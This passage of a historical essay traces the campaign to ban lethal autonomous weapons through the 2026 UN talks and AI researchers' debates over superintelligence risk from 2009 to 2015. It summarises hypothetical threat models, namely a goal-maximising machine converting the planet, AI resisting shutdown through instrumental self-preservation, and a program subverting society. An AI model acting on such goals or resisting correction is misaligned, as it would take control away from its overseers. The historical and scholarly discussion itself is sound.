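Sharkey's objection applies to the second step, because the governor can enforce a rule against shooting civilians only after another part of the robot has identified them. Arkin answered that armies should use such robots only on narrow missions where few civilians are present, and that the robots don't have to be perfect, only better than human soldiers.

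That second point is fair. A reader named Mark, who opposed the weapons himself, put it to campaigners in a comment on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. The campaigners had written that a robot could never tell a frightened civilian from an attacker because it would not understand people's intentions. Mark asked, "What level of understanding do soldiers typically have?"

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who had argued for machine ethics in *Moral Machines*, were less hopeful than Arkin. They thought a robot that behaved ethically in combat would be harder to build than its advocates acknowledged. They also expected some states to deploy robots for the military advantage without solving the problem, so armies might not choose robots as careful as the one Arkin proposed.

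Arkin compared robots with soldiers one attack at a time. If robots halved the civilian deaths in each attack, but governments launched three times as many attacks because their own troops were safe, total civilian deaths would rise by half. An army could also get some of the benefit without autonomy by fitting the governor to a weapon that a person aims, where it could block unlawful shots but not fire on its own. The army would then give up speed and the ability to fight when the enemy jams the radio link, which are among the main reasons for wanting autonomous weapons.

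None of this shows that Arkin was wrong about what robots might one day do. Because he could still be right, a permanent ban is harder to defend on Sharkey's grounds alone. By 2015 Arkin himself favoured a moratorium until robots could meet his standard.

### Ridicule and refusals

The founders had little standing at first. After the Berlin meeting, the British technology site The Register published *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots*, which called Sharkey a "media-Cassandra" and made fun of the girl with the ice cream. The article also brought up Sharkey's actors' union card, Sparrow's interest in male pregnancy and Asaro's documentary about robots and love. Its one serious argument was that if American drone strikes stopped, manned bombers might kill far more people in their place.

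The article is weak evidence on its own, because The Register mocks many people and New Scientist had reported ICRAC's founding quite respectfully. But professional campaigners held a similar opinion. In 2009, the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked people in leading disarmament organisations about autonomous weapons. She recalled on Duck of Minerva that one told her, "You don't need a norm for science fiction." Others pointed out that war zones contained much more serious threats, and that nobody had yet deployed these weapons.

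Those were reasonable grounds. An organisation that could run only one campaign might well prefer to help people who were already losing their legs to cluster bombs. Carpenter found that in the spring of 2011 no non-governmental organisation had autonomous weapons formally on its agenda.

### Carpenter's theory of gatekeepers

Carpenter had begun following the issue in 2007, before anyone knew whether a campaign would form. She therefore avoided a common selection effect, since scholars of advocacy usually study campaigns that are already famous. She also followed other proposals at the time, including payments to civilians harmed in lawful attacks and a ban on circumcising infant boys.

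*Vetting the Advocacy Agenda* (Carpenter 2011) compares four weapons. Campaigners had won bans on landmines and blinding lasers but paid little attention to depleted uranium ammunition or autonomous weapons. Whether a weapon already had victims does not explain the difference. Armies had used both landmines and depleted uranium in war, and people said both had harmed civilians, while blinding lasers and autonomous weapons were both largely future threats.

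She mapped the connections between organisations using the links between their websites, checked which weapons the sites mentioned, and interviewed staff. The best predictor she found was whether Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross, which she regarded as gatekeepers, had joined.

On her account, a gatekeeper's power comes from its position in the network. The staff of a small charity do not want to spend a year on a campaign that nobody else joins, so they watch the organisation that most others are connected to. They can expect partners, press coverage and meetings with diplomats if it adopts an issue, and they have good reason to stay away if it does not. An equally rich organisation with few connections would not have this effect.

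When the gatekeepers' staff choose issues, they also consider which partners an issue would please or annoy and how it fits with their existing work. In 2009 the proposal to ban killer robots came from academics outside the network, and people confused it with drones and science fiction. Three years later it had become a question about protecting civilians under the laws of war, which was the kind of work Human Rights Watch's arms experts already did.

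Events supported Carpenter's theory in one respect. She had published her article while autonomous weapons were still a neglected issue, so she would have been proved wrong if other groups had ignored the issue after Human Rights Watch adopted it in November 2012. Instead, nine well-known organisations joined a steering committee within a month.

The theory is less good at explaining why a gatekeeper changes its mind. A reader of Carpenter's blog asked whether public attention to drone strikes, or the end of the campaign against cluster bombs, might explain the timing. Carpenter replied that such factors often mattered, but frequently worked through relationships between issues and organisations. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a scholar can describe almost any reason for adopting an issue as a relationship of some kind.

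### How Human Rights Watch took up the issue

In September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, gave a speech in Sanremo, where the roboethicists had held their first symposium. He asked whether automated weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants. Carpenter treats the speech as the moment when the issue became legitimate. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *‘Targeting Lethal Weapons’*, found no call to action in it. Kellenberger discussed cyberwarfare and drones first, and he also urged his audience to consider that automated weapons might cause fewer civilian casualties.

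The following month the issue appeared in a planning memo at Human Rights Watch. Mary Wareham, who became the campaign's coordinator, told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that the memo went around for about a year "with no particular urgency". In February 2012, however, the organisation contacted ICRAC about the laws of war, and the two began working together. In March a small British group called Article 36 publicly called for a ban. One of its founders, Richard Moyes, had helped to win the treaty against cluster bombs and had wanted to campaign against autonomous weapons since 2008. In the autumn several groups met in New York and agreed to form a coalition. (The ICRAC founders date this meeting to October, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen to 17 November.)

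On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a report written with a human rights clinic at Harvard. The report sorted weapons by how much control people have over them: in some, a person orders each attack; in others, the machine attacks but a person can stop it; and in the rest, nobody can intervene. It called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, mainly because they could not make the judgements about civilians that the laws of war require.

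This is closest to Sharkey's argument among those the founders made. Carpenter thought the choice was shrewd because the protection of civilians was the argument most likely to persuade military lawyers. Mark thought it was a mistake. He argued that a campaign based on what machines cannot do will get stuck in debates about the limits of AI and may end with a code of conduct. He wanted campaigners to say that people have a right not to be killed by a machine's decision, which is roughly Asaro's argument. Carpenter replied that Human Rights Watch's mandate tied it to human rights and humanitarian law, and that other groups would make other arguments.

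Two days after the report came out, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. It required commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon cannot have written the directive in two days, so the report did not cause it. Progress in military robotics may have helped prompt both documents, though neither Carpenter nor her critics emphasise it much.

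The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began on 23 April 2013 in London, where a friendly-looking robot gave out bumper stickers near Parliament. By mid-May, 29 organisations had joined. Sparrow had used "Killer Robots" as a title in 2007, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen credit Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for the campaign against landmines, with coining the term. She may have recommended it to the campaign.

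### A campaign without victims

Most theories of advocacy would have predicted that the campaign would fail. Campaigners against landmines had counted the dead and shown governments photographs of amputees, but in 2013 no one could point to a victim of the kind of fully autonomous weapon this campaign opposed. No government was willing to take the lead, as Canada had done on landmines, and some experts in the laws of war thought the weapons might spare civilians. Two other international campaigns, against nuclear weapons and against the use of explosives in towns, were already competing for the same money.

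Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen explain the puzzle through the careers of professional campaigners. People who have spent ten years learning how to get a weapon banned look for another one to ban when they finish. They know one another, move between organisations and take their methods with them. The treaty against cluster bombs came into force in August 2010, which left some of them free to work on something else. An organisation that joins a new campaign early can also influence how everyone describes the problem, so its staff have a reason to hurry once a rival shows interest. On this account, Human Rights Watch acted because Article 36 was about to take up the issue.

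There is good evidence for the part about careers. Seven of the eight groups on the steering committee had worked closely on the landmine campaign or had leaders who had. Several of the groups had never worked on autonomous weapons. Steven Goose, who edited *Losing Humanity*, was married to Williams, who commented on the draft. Wareham said of her organisation, "We don't do arms control", and called its work humanitarian disarmament.

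The account of rivalry is weaker. Human Rights Watch contacted ICRAC in February 2012, a month before Article 36 made its public call. The published dates don't support a race, though Human Rights Watch staff might have heard privately about the call beforehand. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also write that ICRAC wanted regulation and that the professionals replaced this with a ban. But ICRAC's first statement had already put a ban on autonomous weapons up for discussion, and the Berlin majority endorsed one in 2010. The professionals dropped most of ICRAC's other proposals, including the limits on remotely controlled drones that mattered so much to Altmann.

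All six of their cases are also campaigns that somebody launched. Such a study can show that the same people recur across campaigns, but it can't show which proposals they rejected. Carpenter's cases of neglected weapons are better evidence on that.

The events of 2012 are a rough test of the two accounts. Moyes had the skills, the contacts and the wish to start a campaign, and by the spring Article 36 had called for a ban, but no coalition formed until Human Rights Watch was ready to lead one in the autumn. This suggests that Carpenter is right about what makes an issue spread, and that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen better explain why the people inside a gatekeeper wanted this issue.

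Campaigners could also cite a precedent for banning a weapon without waiting for victims. Governments had banned blinding lasers in 1995, before armies used them widely, and both gatekeepers had worked for that ban.

The lack of victims still hurt the campaign later. Laura Boillot of Article 36 said in 2017 that earlier campaigns had depended heavily on presenting the victims' perspective, which this one could not do. Funding fell, and some members gave the campaign little more than their names. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom was the best-connected member in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's analysis, but in June 2017 its disarmament website had 280 mentions of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and 28 of killer robots.

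### The United Nations meeting of May 2014

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's expert on unlawful killings, recommended that every state halt work on lethal autonomous robots until governments had agreed on rules. A year later, 87 countries sent representatives to Geneva for four days of talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty has separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiaries and blinding lasers, and campaigners wanted to add one on autonomous weapons.

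Sharkey (2014) described the meeting in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*. He debated Arkin before the delegates about whether robots could comply with the laws of war, and Asaro spoke on the morality of leaving it to people to decide whether to kill. Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, Pakistan and the Holy See called for a ban. No country argued strongly for the weapons, though Israel and the Czech Republic spoke of their attractions.

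ICRAC had asked for an international discussion, and it got one in less than five years, without a disaster to prompt it. Few of the people who had warned about machines since Butler had achieved this. But governments can discuss a weapon without ever restricting it, and because the convention's members decide by consensus, a single state can block an agreement. Carpenter's gatekeepers could persuade other campaigners to join, but they had no comparable influence over Russia or the United States.

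By November 2018, 28 countries had called for a ban. Twenty-six of them were linked to the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing states, and many worried more about falling further behind rich countries' armies than about the humanitarian case. Britain, France, Israel, Russia and the United States opposed new law. At a conference in December 2021, the members again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty and instead let their expert group continue (News, *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots*, 2021).

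### What states had agreed by late 2026

In 2023 the members asked the experts to draw up elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The experts could therefore write rules without deciding whether the rules would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the work, and the group adopted a text in early September 2026. According to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), 128 countries made the agreement, which covered a definition of the weapons.

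Much of the bargaining was over word order. A participant from a South Korean peace group described it in OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (roughly, "After ten years of delay, thirty hours of cramming"). Pakistan, Brazil, Norway and the Red Cross wanted the definition to refer to a "group of specific targets", but the final text has "the specific group of targets". Pakistan's delegate feared that a data profile, such as people in uniform carrying weapons, might count as a specific group. A machine that chose its own victims from the profile would then fall outside the definition. The participant added that a farmer in a khaki shirt carrying a long tool might fit such a profile.

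The United States also succeeded in putting "control" before "human judgement". Egypt objected that a state might then claim to comply by fitting a safety device. Ireland and Norway secured a sentence saying that people must use their judgement to decide what the laws of war require in practice, and must carry it out.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others had removed from the text: references to the design and development of weapons, and to ethics, predictability and explainability. The text restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but using such weapons was already unlawful. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?", and the quarrels over word order suggest that this description is partly right.

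By then 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including a majority of the convention's members. In October, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Before the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members begin negotiating.

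The conference ended before dawn on 21 November without doing so. Business Standard's *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Members gave the experts two more years to develop an agreement and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that the possibility of a binding treaty was "still open". The UN secretary-general had wanted one finished by the end of 2026.

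| Question | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Do the existing laws of war apply to autonomous weapons? | Agreed |
| What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon? | Agreed in a working text that binds nobody |
| Must people exercise judgement and control? | Agreed as necessary for complying with the laws of war, with the details in dispute |
| Should states develop an international agreement? | Agreed, with two years to do it |
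| Will the agreement be legally binding? | Undecided |
| Should the law ban autonomous weapons that target people? | Not agreed |

Autonomous weapons may now have victims, but the campaign still has trouble identifying them. Activists told the Associated Press, in Mint's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, that drones able to strike by themselves had already been used in a few conflicts. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. A photograph of someone injured by a landmine leaves little doubt about the weapon, but a drone's victim usually can't tell whether a person chose to fire.

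Some observers and former military officials now say states should consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single country could block them. Campaigners won the treaties on landmines and cluster bombs that way. Diplomats warned in 2021 that a ban among countries that don't make autonomous weapons would achieve little. The landmine treaty had a wider effect, since mines fell out of favour even with some governments that never signed it. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine, that they were leaving the treaty.

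## Leading AI researchers dismiss the alarm in 2009 and some reconsider by 2015

In 2009, people who wanted rules for autonomous weapons could point to armed forces that planned to buy them. Nobody was close to building the superhuman machine that Vinge and Yudkowsky feared. AI researchers could have told the public how seriously to take that fear, but they had never considered the question as a profession. When a group of them did consider it, most were not worried.

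Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher, convened the group in 2008 as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). In The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), he said researchers would eventually have to make some sort of statement because of "the rising voice of the technorati" and of people who feared intelligent machines. He thought something new had appeared in the previous five to eight years. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said, comparing the appeal of their ideas to that of the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take believers up to heaven.

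### Who was on the panel

AAAI lists 25 members of its Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The others included Tom Mitchell, a leading machine learning researcher; Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a desert race in 2005; and Andrew Ng, then at Stanford.

The society's description of the panel's task named Good and Vinge as sources of the idea of an intelligence explosion. Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Joy were not on the panel, nor were the founders of robot ethics and machine ethics, including Veruggio, Arkin and the Andersons. *Smart machines*, a New Scientist article (Campbell, 2009), mentioned ethical and legal scholars on the panel. Margaret Boden was a philosopher and cognitive scientist, and Edwina Rissland worked on AI and law, but nearly all the members were computer scientists.

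The panel did not include Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, or Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who had kept working on neural networks while many colleagues lost interest. Their absence looks more important now than it did at the time.

The members divided into three subgroups. David McAllester chaired one on the pace of progress and the loss of control, and David Waltz chaired one on ethics and law. Milind Tambe's subgroup was supposed to study the "nature and timing" of disruptive advances, but in the panel's published findings, the corresponding subgroup dealt with shorter-term challenges and gave no dates.

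After months of emails and calls, 19 members met on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) acknowledged the symbolism but wrote that they chose Asilomar mainly because it was a fabulous place for a reflective meeting. They also noted that the biologists had met during a moratorium, after sudden advances, whereas AI researchers were complaining that their field moved too slowly.

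### The verdict

Horvitz and Selman published their interim report in August 2009. It recorded "overall skepticism" about "the prospect of an intelligence explosion", a "coming singularity" and "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". The subgroup on control suggested telling people outside the field about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and turning their attention to shorter-term problems.

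The members nevertheless agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, to reduce unexpected outcomes. To verify a hospital robot, for example, engineers would have to show that it would not drop a patient in any situation it could meet, which is much harder than testing it on a few hundred patients. Some members also wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" properly and work out how likely its different forms were. People who later summarised the verdict as "there is no risk" left out these calls for research.

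The other subgroups found more to worry about, including a virus that would learn from someone's messages, voice and bank details, and then impersonate that person. Mitchell said of criminals, "If we could do it, they could." Waltz's subgroup discussed who should pay when a machine does something costly that nobody foresaw, and how people would respond to machines that seem to care about them.

Horvitz had built such a machine himself. When a mother told his medical system that her child had diarrhoea, the face on the screen replied, "Oh no, sorry to hear that." Weizenbaum had objected to computer therapists in 1976, but a physician told Horvitz that this was a great idea and added, "I have no time for that."

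### The missing reasons

The subgroup on control wanted to share "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists" with the public, but Horvitz and Selman hardly explained it. They came closest when they called progress in AI "relatively graceful" and said researchers found its pace somewhat disappointing.

Campbell learned a little more from a briefing at a conference in Pasadena that July. The members all agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle, and their guesses about when it might arrive ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. Most thought an intelligence explosion was unlikely in the foreseeable future because no existing project could lead to systems that improve themselves. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University said much of the research was aimed at building "idiot-savants" good at one narrow task.

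The panel seems never to have published a fuller account. A book on the Singularity reprinted the findings as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), which still included a promise of a final report.

One critic emailed McAllester to ask whether anyone had shared the rationale. McAllester, who chaired the subgroup that described scientists as comfortable, disagreed with part of its verdict. He replied that many people had supported the wording, but that he would not dismiss the possibility of an AI chain reaction, his name for a machine repeatedly improving itself, in the next few decades. He said he was trying as hard as he could to make it happen. Lance Fortnow's *The Singularity* (2009) reports that McAllester had already told a colleague that the Singularity might come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. Horvitz once compared expecting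 a virtual receptionist to take over the world with expecting a kite to evolve into a 747, but when the interviewer asked whether the Singularity was therefore ridiculous, he said he had mixed feelings.

None of this shows that the majority was wrong. But the panel published no vote, so outsiders couldn't tell how large the majority was and had to accept its conclusion mainly on the members' reputations.

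### The case for the panel

Using the authority of experts to tell the public not to worry was boundary work. Horvitz and Selman attributed the fears to "lay people", futurists, novelists and film-makers, and contrasted them with a "panel of experts". Yet the idea they were assessing came from Good, and Wiener had published his warning in *Science*. Unlike the cryobiologists who shut out the cryonicists, the panel's members at least read the outsiders' work, and some thought it deserved technical study.

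A social motive does not make the judgement a bad one, and Martin Rees, who had no AI profession to defend, had reached a similar view. He too likened belief in the Singularity to belief in the Rapture, even though he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century in *Our Final Century* (2003). Burden et al. call his scepticism perfectly reasonable. Rees still thought such risks worth studying, and he later co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype.

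The evidence of 2009 favoured the sceptics on several points. Nothing like Good's ultraintelligent machine existed, although his date for it had passed. Robots could barely recognise everyday objects, and the New York Times illustrated its article with one that had plugged itself into a wall socket. Nobody knew how to build a machine that could start redesigning itself.

This was a weak reason for comfort. At least one member thought human-level machines were possible within 20 years, and anyone who expects them that soon should want to know how long it would take to make them safe. The panel published no estimate of how long that would take. A low probability is also less comforting when the possible loss is very large, which is presumably why some members wanted to know how low the probability was.

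Critics outside the panel disagreed with it in different ways. Hibbard (2010), in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices*, accepted that people might keep control of their machines but feared what the owners would do with them. He expected mass unemployment, robot armies loyal to dictators, and a class system in which the rich could buy larger minds. The computer scientist Itamar Arel, in a comment printed with the 2012 text, thought the panel's report reflected researchers' frustration at the lack of a breakthrough. He warned that dismissing human-level AI might be "a historical mistake of epic proportions" and singled out deep learning as a promising method. Vinge, in a much milder comment, endorsed the panel's interest in collaboration between people and computers and wrote that no one needed to "cry in the wilderness" because more and more people would join in, mostly for happy reasons.

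### Selman's account of what changed

On 4 January 2015 Selman told a private conference in Puerto Rico that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. His slides (Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*) are undated, so the date comes from the conference programme. He recalled that the mood in 2009 was "careful study but no high urgency", and that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed over-hyped. This was gentler than the 2009 text, which reported a proposal to tell the public that the radical outcomes were unlikely.

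Selman's main explanation was that machine perception had finally started to work. For more than fifty years, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that assumed something else would supply a description of the world. Selman said Thrun's prize-winning car had driven around "blind". A program that can plan how to fetch a cup is of little use to a robot that can't find the cup, so an advance in perception can also make decades of earlier work on planning useful.

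The advance came from deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The central ideas behind these networks dated from the mid-1980s, but they had needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman admitted that researchers had not predicted this, and that many had given up on neural networks. So a panel of experts could have been right about every existing project in 2009 and still have poorly predicted the state of the field in 2015.

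Selman's other reason was that Google, Facebook and Baidu were investing in AI on a scale the field had never seen. He did not claim that the hard problems were solved, and he doubted that machines yet had the common sense to understand some sentences that people find easy. For example, a person who reads that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows that "it" refers to the table.

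Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about AI's future are best understood as philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than about the technologies. The panel's range of guesses fits this well, since the members knew the same machines but their guesses differed by a factor of fifty. Selman's account, in which many researchers changed their minds because the machines had changed, fits less well.

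His evidence was informal, however. He gave no figures for how many researchers had held either view, and he spoke at a meeting that attracted people interested in the danger.

### Progress, a book and famous names

Between 2012 and 2015 AI improved quickly, Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, and several famous people said they were worried.

Technical progress probably did the most to change researchers' minds. Selman, who knew them, put it first, and it undercut the panel's main reason for scepticism, that nothing then under way led towards the feared machines. But progress can't explain everything, because it doesn't by itself show that more advanced AI would be dangerous. Ng had worked on AI at Google and had seen the progress up close, and he remained unworried. Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind, made an ethics board a condition of selling it to Google in 2014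 and said he and his co-founders had felt "for a long time" that people must use AI responsibly.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) collected such arguments. Burden et al. recount one about a machine whose task is to make a million paperclips and then shut down. The machine can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it counts again, and it could always become slightly more certain by turning more of the planet into counting equipment. Bostrom called this kind of result perverse instantiation, meaning that a system achieves its stated goal in a way nobody wanted.

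Telling the paperclip machine to stop when it is 99 percent sure it has met its goal might fix it, but it is far harder to find every such gap in an instruction like "cure cancer". The example also assumes a machine that maximises its goal without limit. Burden et al. observe that humans are intelligent without behaving this way, so an intelligent machine might not either.

Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised the book, which brought these arguments to a wider audience. Burden et al. say only that the publicity "may have contributed" to the later growth in research and funding. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been making many of the arguments for a decade, and most AI researchers had taken no notice, so the book probably succeeded partly because its readers had just seen machines improve.

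The best-known endorsement from inside AI came before the book, in the spring of 2014, when Russell wrote an article with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". Wei's *We should take Skynet seriously* quotes their comparison with a superior alien civilisation that sends word it will arrive in a few decades. People would hardly reply that they would leave the lights on, but the four thought this was more or less how people were treating AI.

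Hawking's name got the article read, but fame from other fields impressed AI researchers less and gave sceptics an easy reply. Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview with Ng, described Hawking and Musk as people "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". That objection didn't apply to Russell, since many AI researchers had learned the subject from his textbook. He wanted them to change how they did their work, not give it up as Joy had asked in 2000.

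Russell's argument was close to Wiener's, but he aimed it at his colleagues' normal method of giving a machine a fixed objective and making the machine as good as possible at achieving it. He called this bad engineering.

Nobody asked a large sample of researchers why they had changed their minds, so any ranking of these causes is partly guesswork. Musk and Hawking probably did more to attract press coverage and money, and Russell did more to make the concern respectable within AI.

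### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark, Tallinn and three others founded in 2014, invited AI researchers to San Juan for the first weekend of January 2015. The official aim was to find research that would increase AI's benefits and avoid its pitfalls. The arrangements also made it easy for cautious academics to attend.

The programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Horvitz and Selman, the co-chairs of the 2009 panel, on the organising committee. The other members included Russell, his co-author Peter Norvig of Google, the three founders of DeepMind, and Francesca Rossi, president of the body that runs the main international AI conference. A professor who received the invitation would have recognised most of these names.

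The organisers admitted no journalists and promised not to share anybody's remarks without permission. They did not announce the conference until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*. This let participants discuss superhuman machines without attracting sensational press coverage. After the 2009 meeting, the New York Times had run a headline about scientists worrying that machines might outsmart man, although most members had been sceptical.

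Saturday afternoon's session was about jobs and the economy. On Sunday morning the participants discussed when human-level AI might arrive. The organisers left the strangest question, whether machines would have goals, until four o'clock that afternoon. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk then spoke on the intelligence explosion, and Vinge and Yudkowsky joined the panel discussion.

The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) lists five of the 2009 panellists as participants: Boden, Dietterich, Mitchell, David Parkes and Selman. It does not list Ng. Anthony Aguirre, one of the organisers, recalled in *To Fear AI, or Not, That Is the Question* (2023) that the mood was positive and collegial and that giant companies were not yet competing with one another. However, Selman's slides had already listed Google, Facebook and Baidu as reasons for the field's acceleration.

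### A letter that sceptics could sign

The open letter that followed said that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was "important and timely" and could start at once. It did not mention extinction. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the first version of the accompanying list of research priorities, with comments from Dietterich, Horvitz, Parkes, Selman and others. The list began with short-term subjects, starting with AI's effect on the economy. Lawyers, economists and computer security experts could all find subjects from their own fields on it and work on them without believing in an intelligence explosion.

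CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories on 11 January. Dietterich, by then president of AAAI, signed, as did Horvitz, Norvig, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and all three founders of CSER, including Rees. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the time AAAI's magazine printed the letter as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). Musk gave the institute $10 million to fund such research, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015).

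The letter's wording attracted many people, but it also makes their signatures hard to interpret. The 2009 panel had already asked for research on verifying the behaviour of complex systems, so Horvitz could sign in 2015 without retracting anything he had written then. Another signatory might have cared only about driverless cars. The letter is good evidence that AI researchers had become willing to be listed alongside Yudkowsky, but much weaker evidence that they agreed with him.

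Futurism's *What is AI?* reports that most AI researchers at the conference guessed human-level AI would arrive before 2060. But they had accepted an invitation to discuss that subject, and a date in the 2050s would have been well within the range of guesses in 2009.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng made the best-known objection in February 2015, in the interview published by Splinter. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might become serious problems in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but he didn't know how to work on either productively. He worried more about jobs, and *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reported that he was still making the Mars comparison a year later.

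Ng had a technical reason for expecting human-level AI to take a long time. Translation programs had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people who had read a fraction of it. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. Within a few years, however, networks trained on large quantities of text could write essays, hold conversations and add numbers, as Burden et al. describe. Ng was right that people learn from far less text, but this difference was a poor guide to how soon machines would become more general. It is debatable whether the newer networks already count as "significantly different", since they relied on a new architecture as well as on scale.

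Russell answered Ng in 2019 in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He wrote that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could say how long a solution would take. Since companies were already spending heavily on more capable AI, he thought a better Mars comparison than Ng's was a plan to move everyone there without considering what they would breathe.

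This addresses Ng's point about timing, but only partly addresses his doubt that anyone could do useful work. Astronomers can measure an asteroid's size and path, but in 2015 nobody knew how a superhuman machine would work, and safety methods for one design might be useless for another. The research priorities were an attempt to answer this doubt with problems that people could study on existing systems. That early work would be useful if the dangerous systems turned out to resemble existing ones, but much of it might not be if Ng was right that very different algorithms were needed.

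LeCun, by then head of AI research at Facebook, took a position between the two. According to a summary in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion from March 2015, he thought that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it was, and that people should talk about the risk but not act on it yet. This policy is reasonable if someone will recognise the right moment to act, but Selman had just described how his profession failed to foresee deep learning.

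LeCun also held that machines would have no instinct for self-preservation unless people built one in. Samuel had said much the same to Wiener in 1960. Russell replied that self-preservation helps with almost any objective, an example of instrumental convergence. His reply applies to machines that can foresee being switched off and plan to avoid it, but not to a translation program, so the disagreement depends partly on what sort of machines people will build.

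The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubted that a program could be clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of its goals without understanding the trouble it was causing. Russell answered that the program might understand the trouble and not care about it. His answer was sound, since a burglar usually knows that his victims will be upset and steals from them anyway.

Oren Etzioni, another member of the 2009 panel, compared the worriers to weavers who threw their shoes into mechanical looms. He complained that they ignored AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Russell said that nobody accuses nuclear engineers of opposing electricity when they ask for control of the reaction.

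Some researchers became more dismissive after 2015. The 2009 panel had agreed that human-level AI was possible in principle. In 2016 a panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that Horvitz had started, wrote that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". The panel may have meant only the robots in films, but Russell took it to be denying that superhuman AI was possible at all. He suspected that its motive was tribalism, an instinct to defend AI against attack. He also complained that it had given no arguments or evidence, a complaint that critics had made about the 2009 panel.

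## Money, recruitment and concern inside AI companies, 2015 to 2026

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million, a hundred times Thiel's 2006 gift to the Singularity Institute. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and in July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, including some by Russell, Dietterich and Bostrom. Professors could now apply for AI safety grants much as they would for any other research funding. Over the next eleven years, work on AI risk became a profession, and many of the people in it joined the companies building the systems that concerned them.

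### Two fortunes

Most of the larger grants came from two fortunes. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supplied most of the money that Open Philanthropy gave away. Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for the FTX Future Fund.

| Year | Source of the money | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Musk | $10 million | Grants through the Future of Life Institute |
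| 2016 | Open Philanthropy | $5.6 million | Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory |
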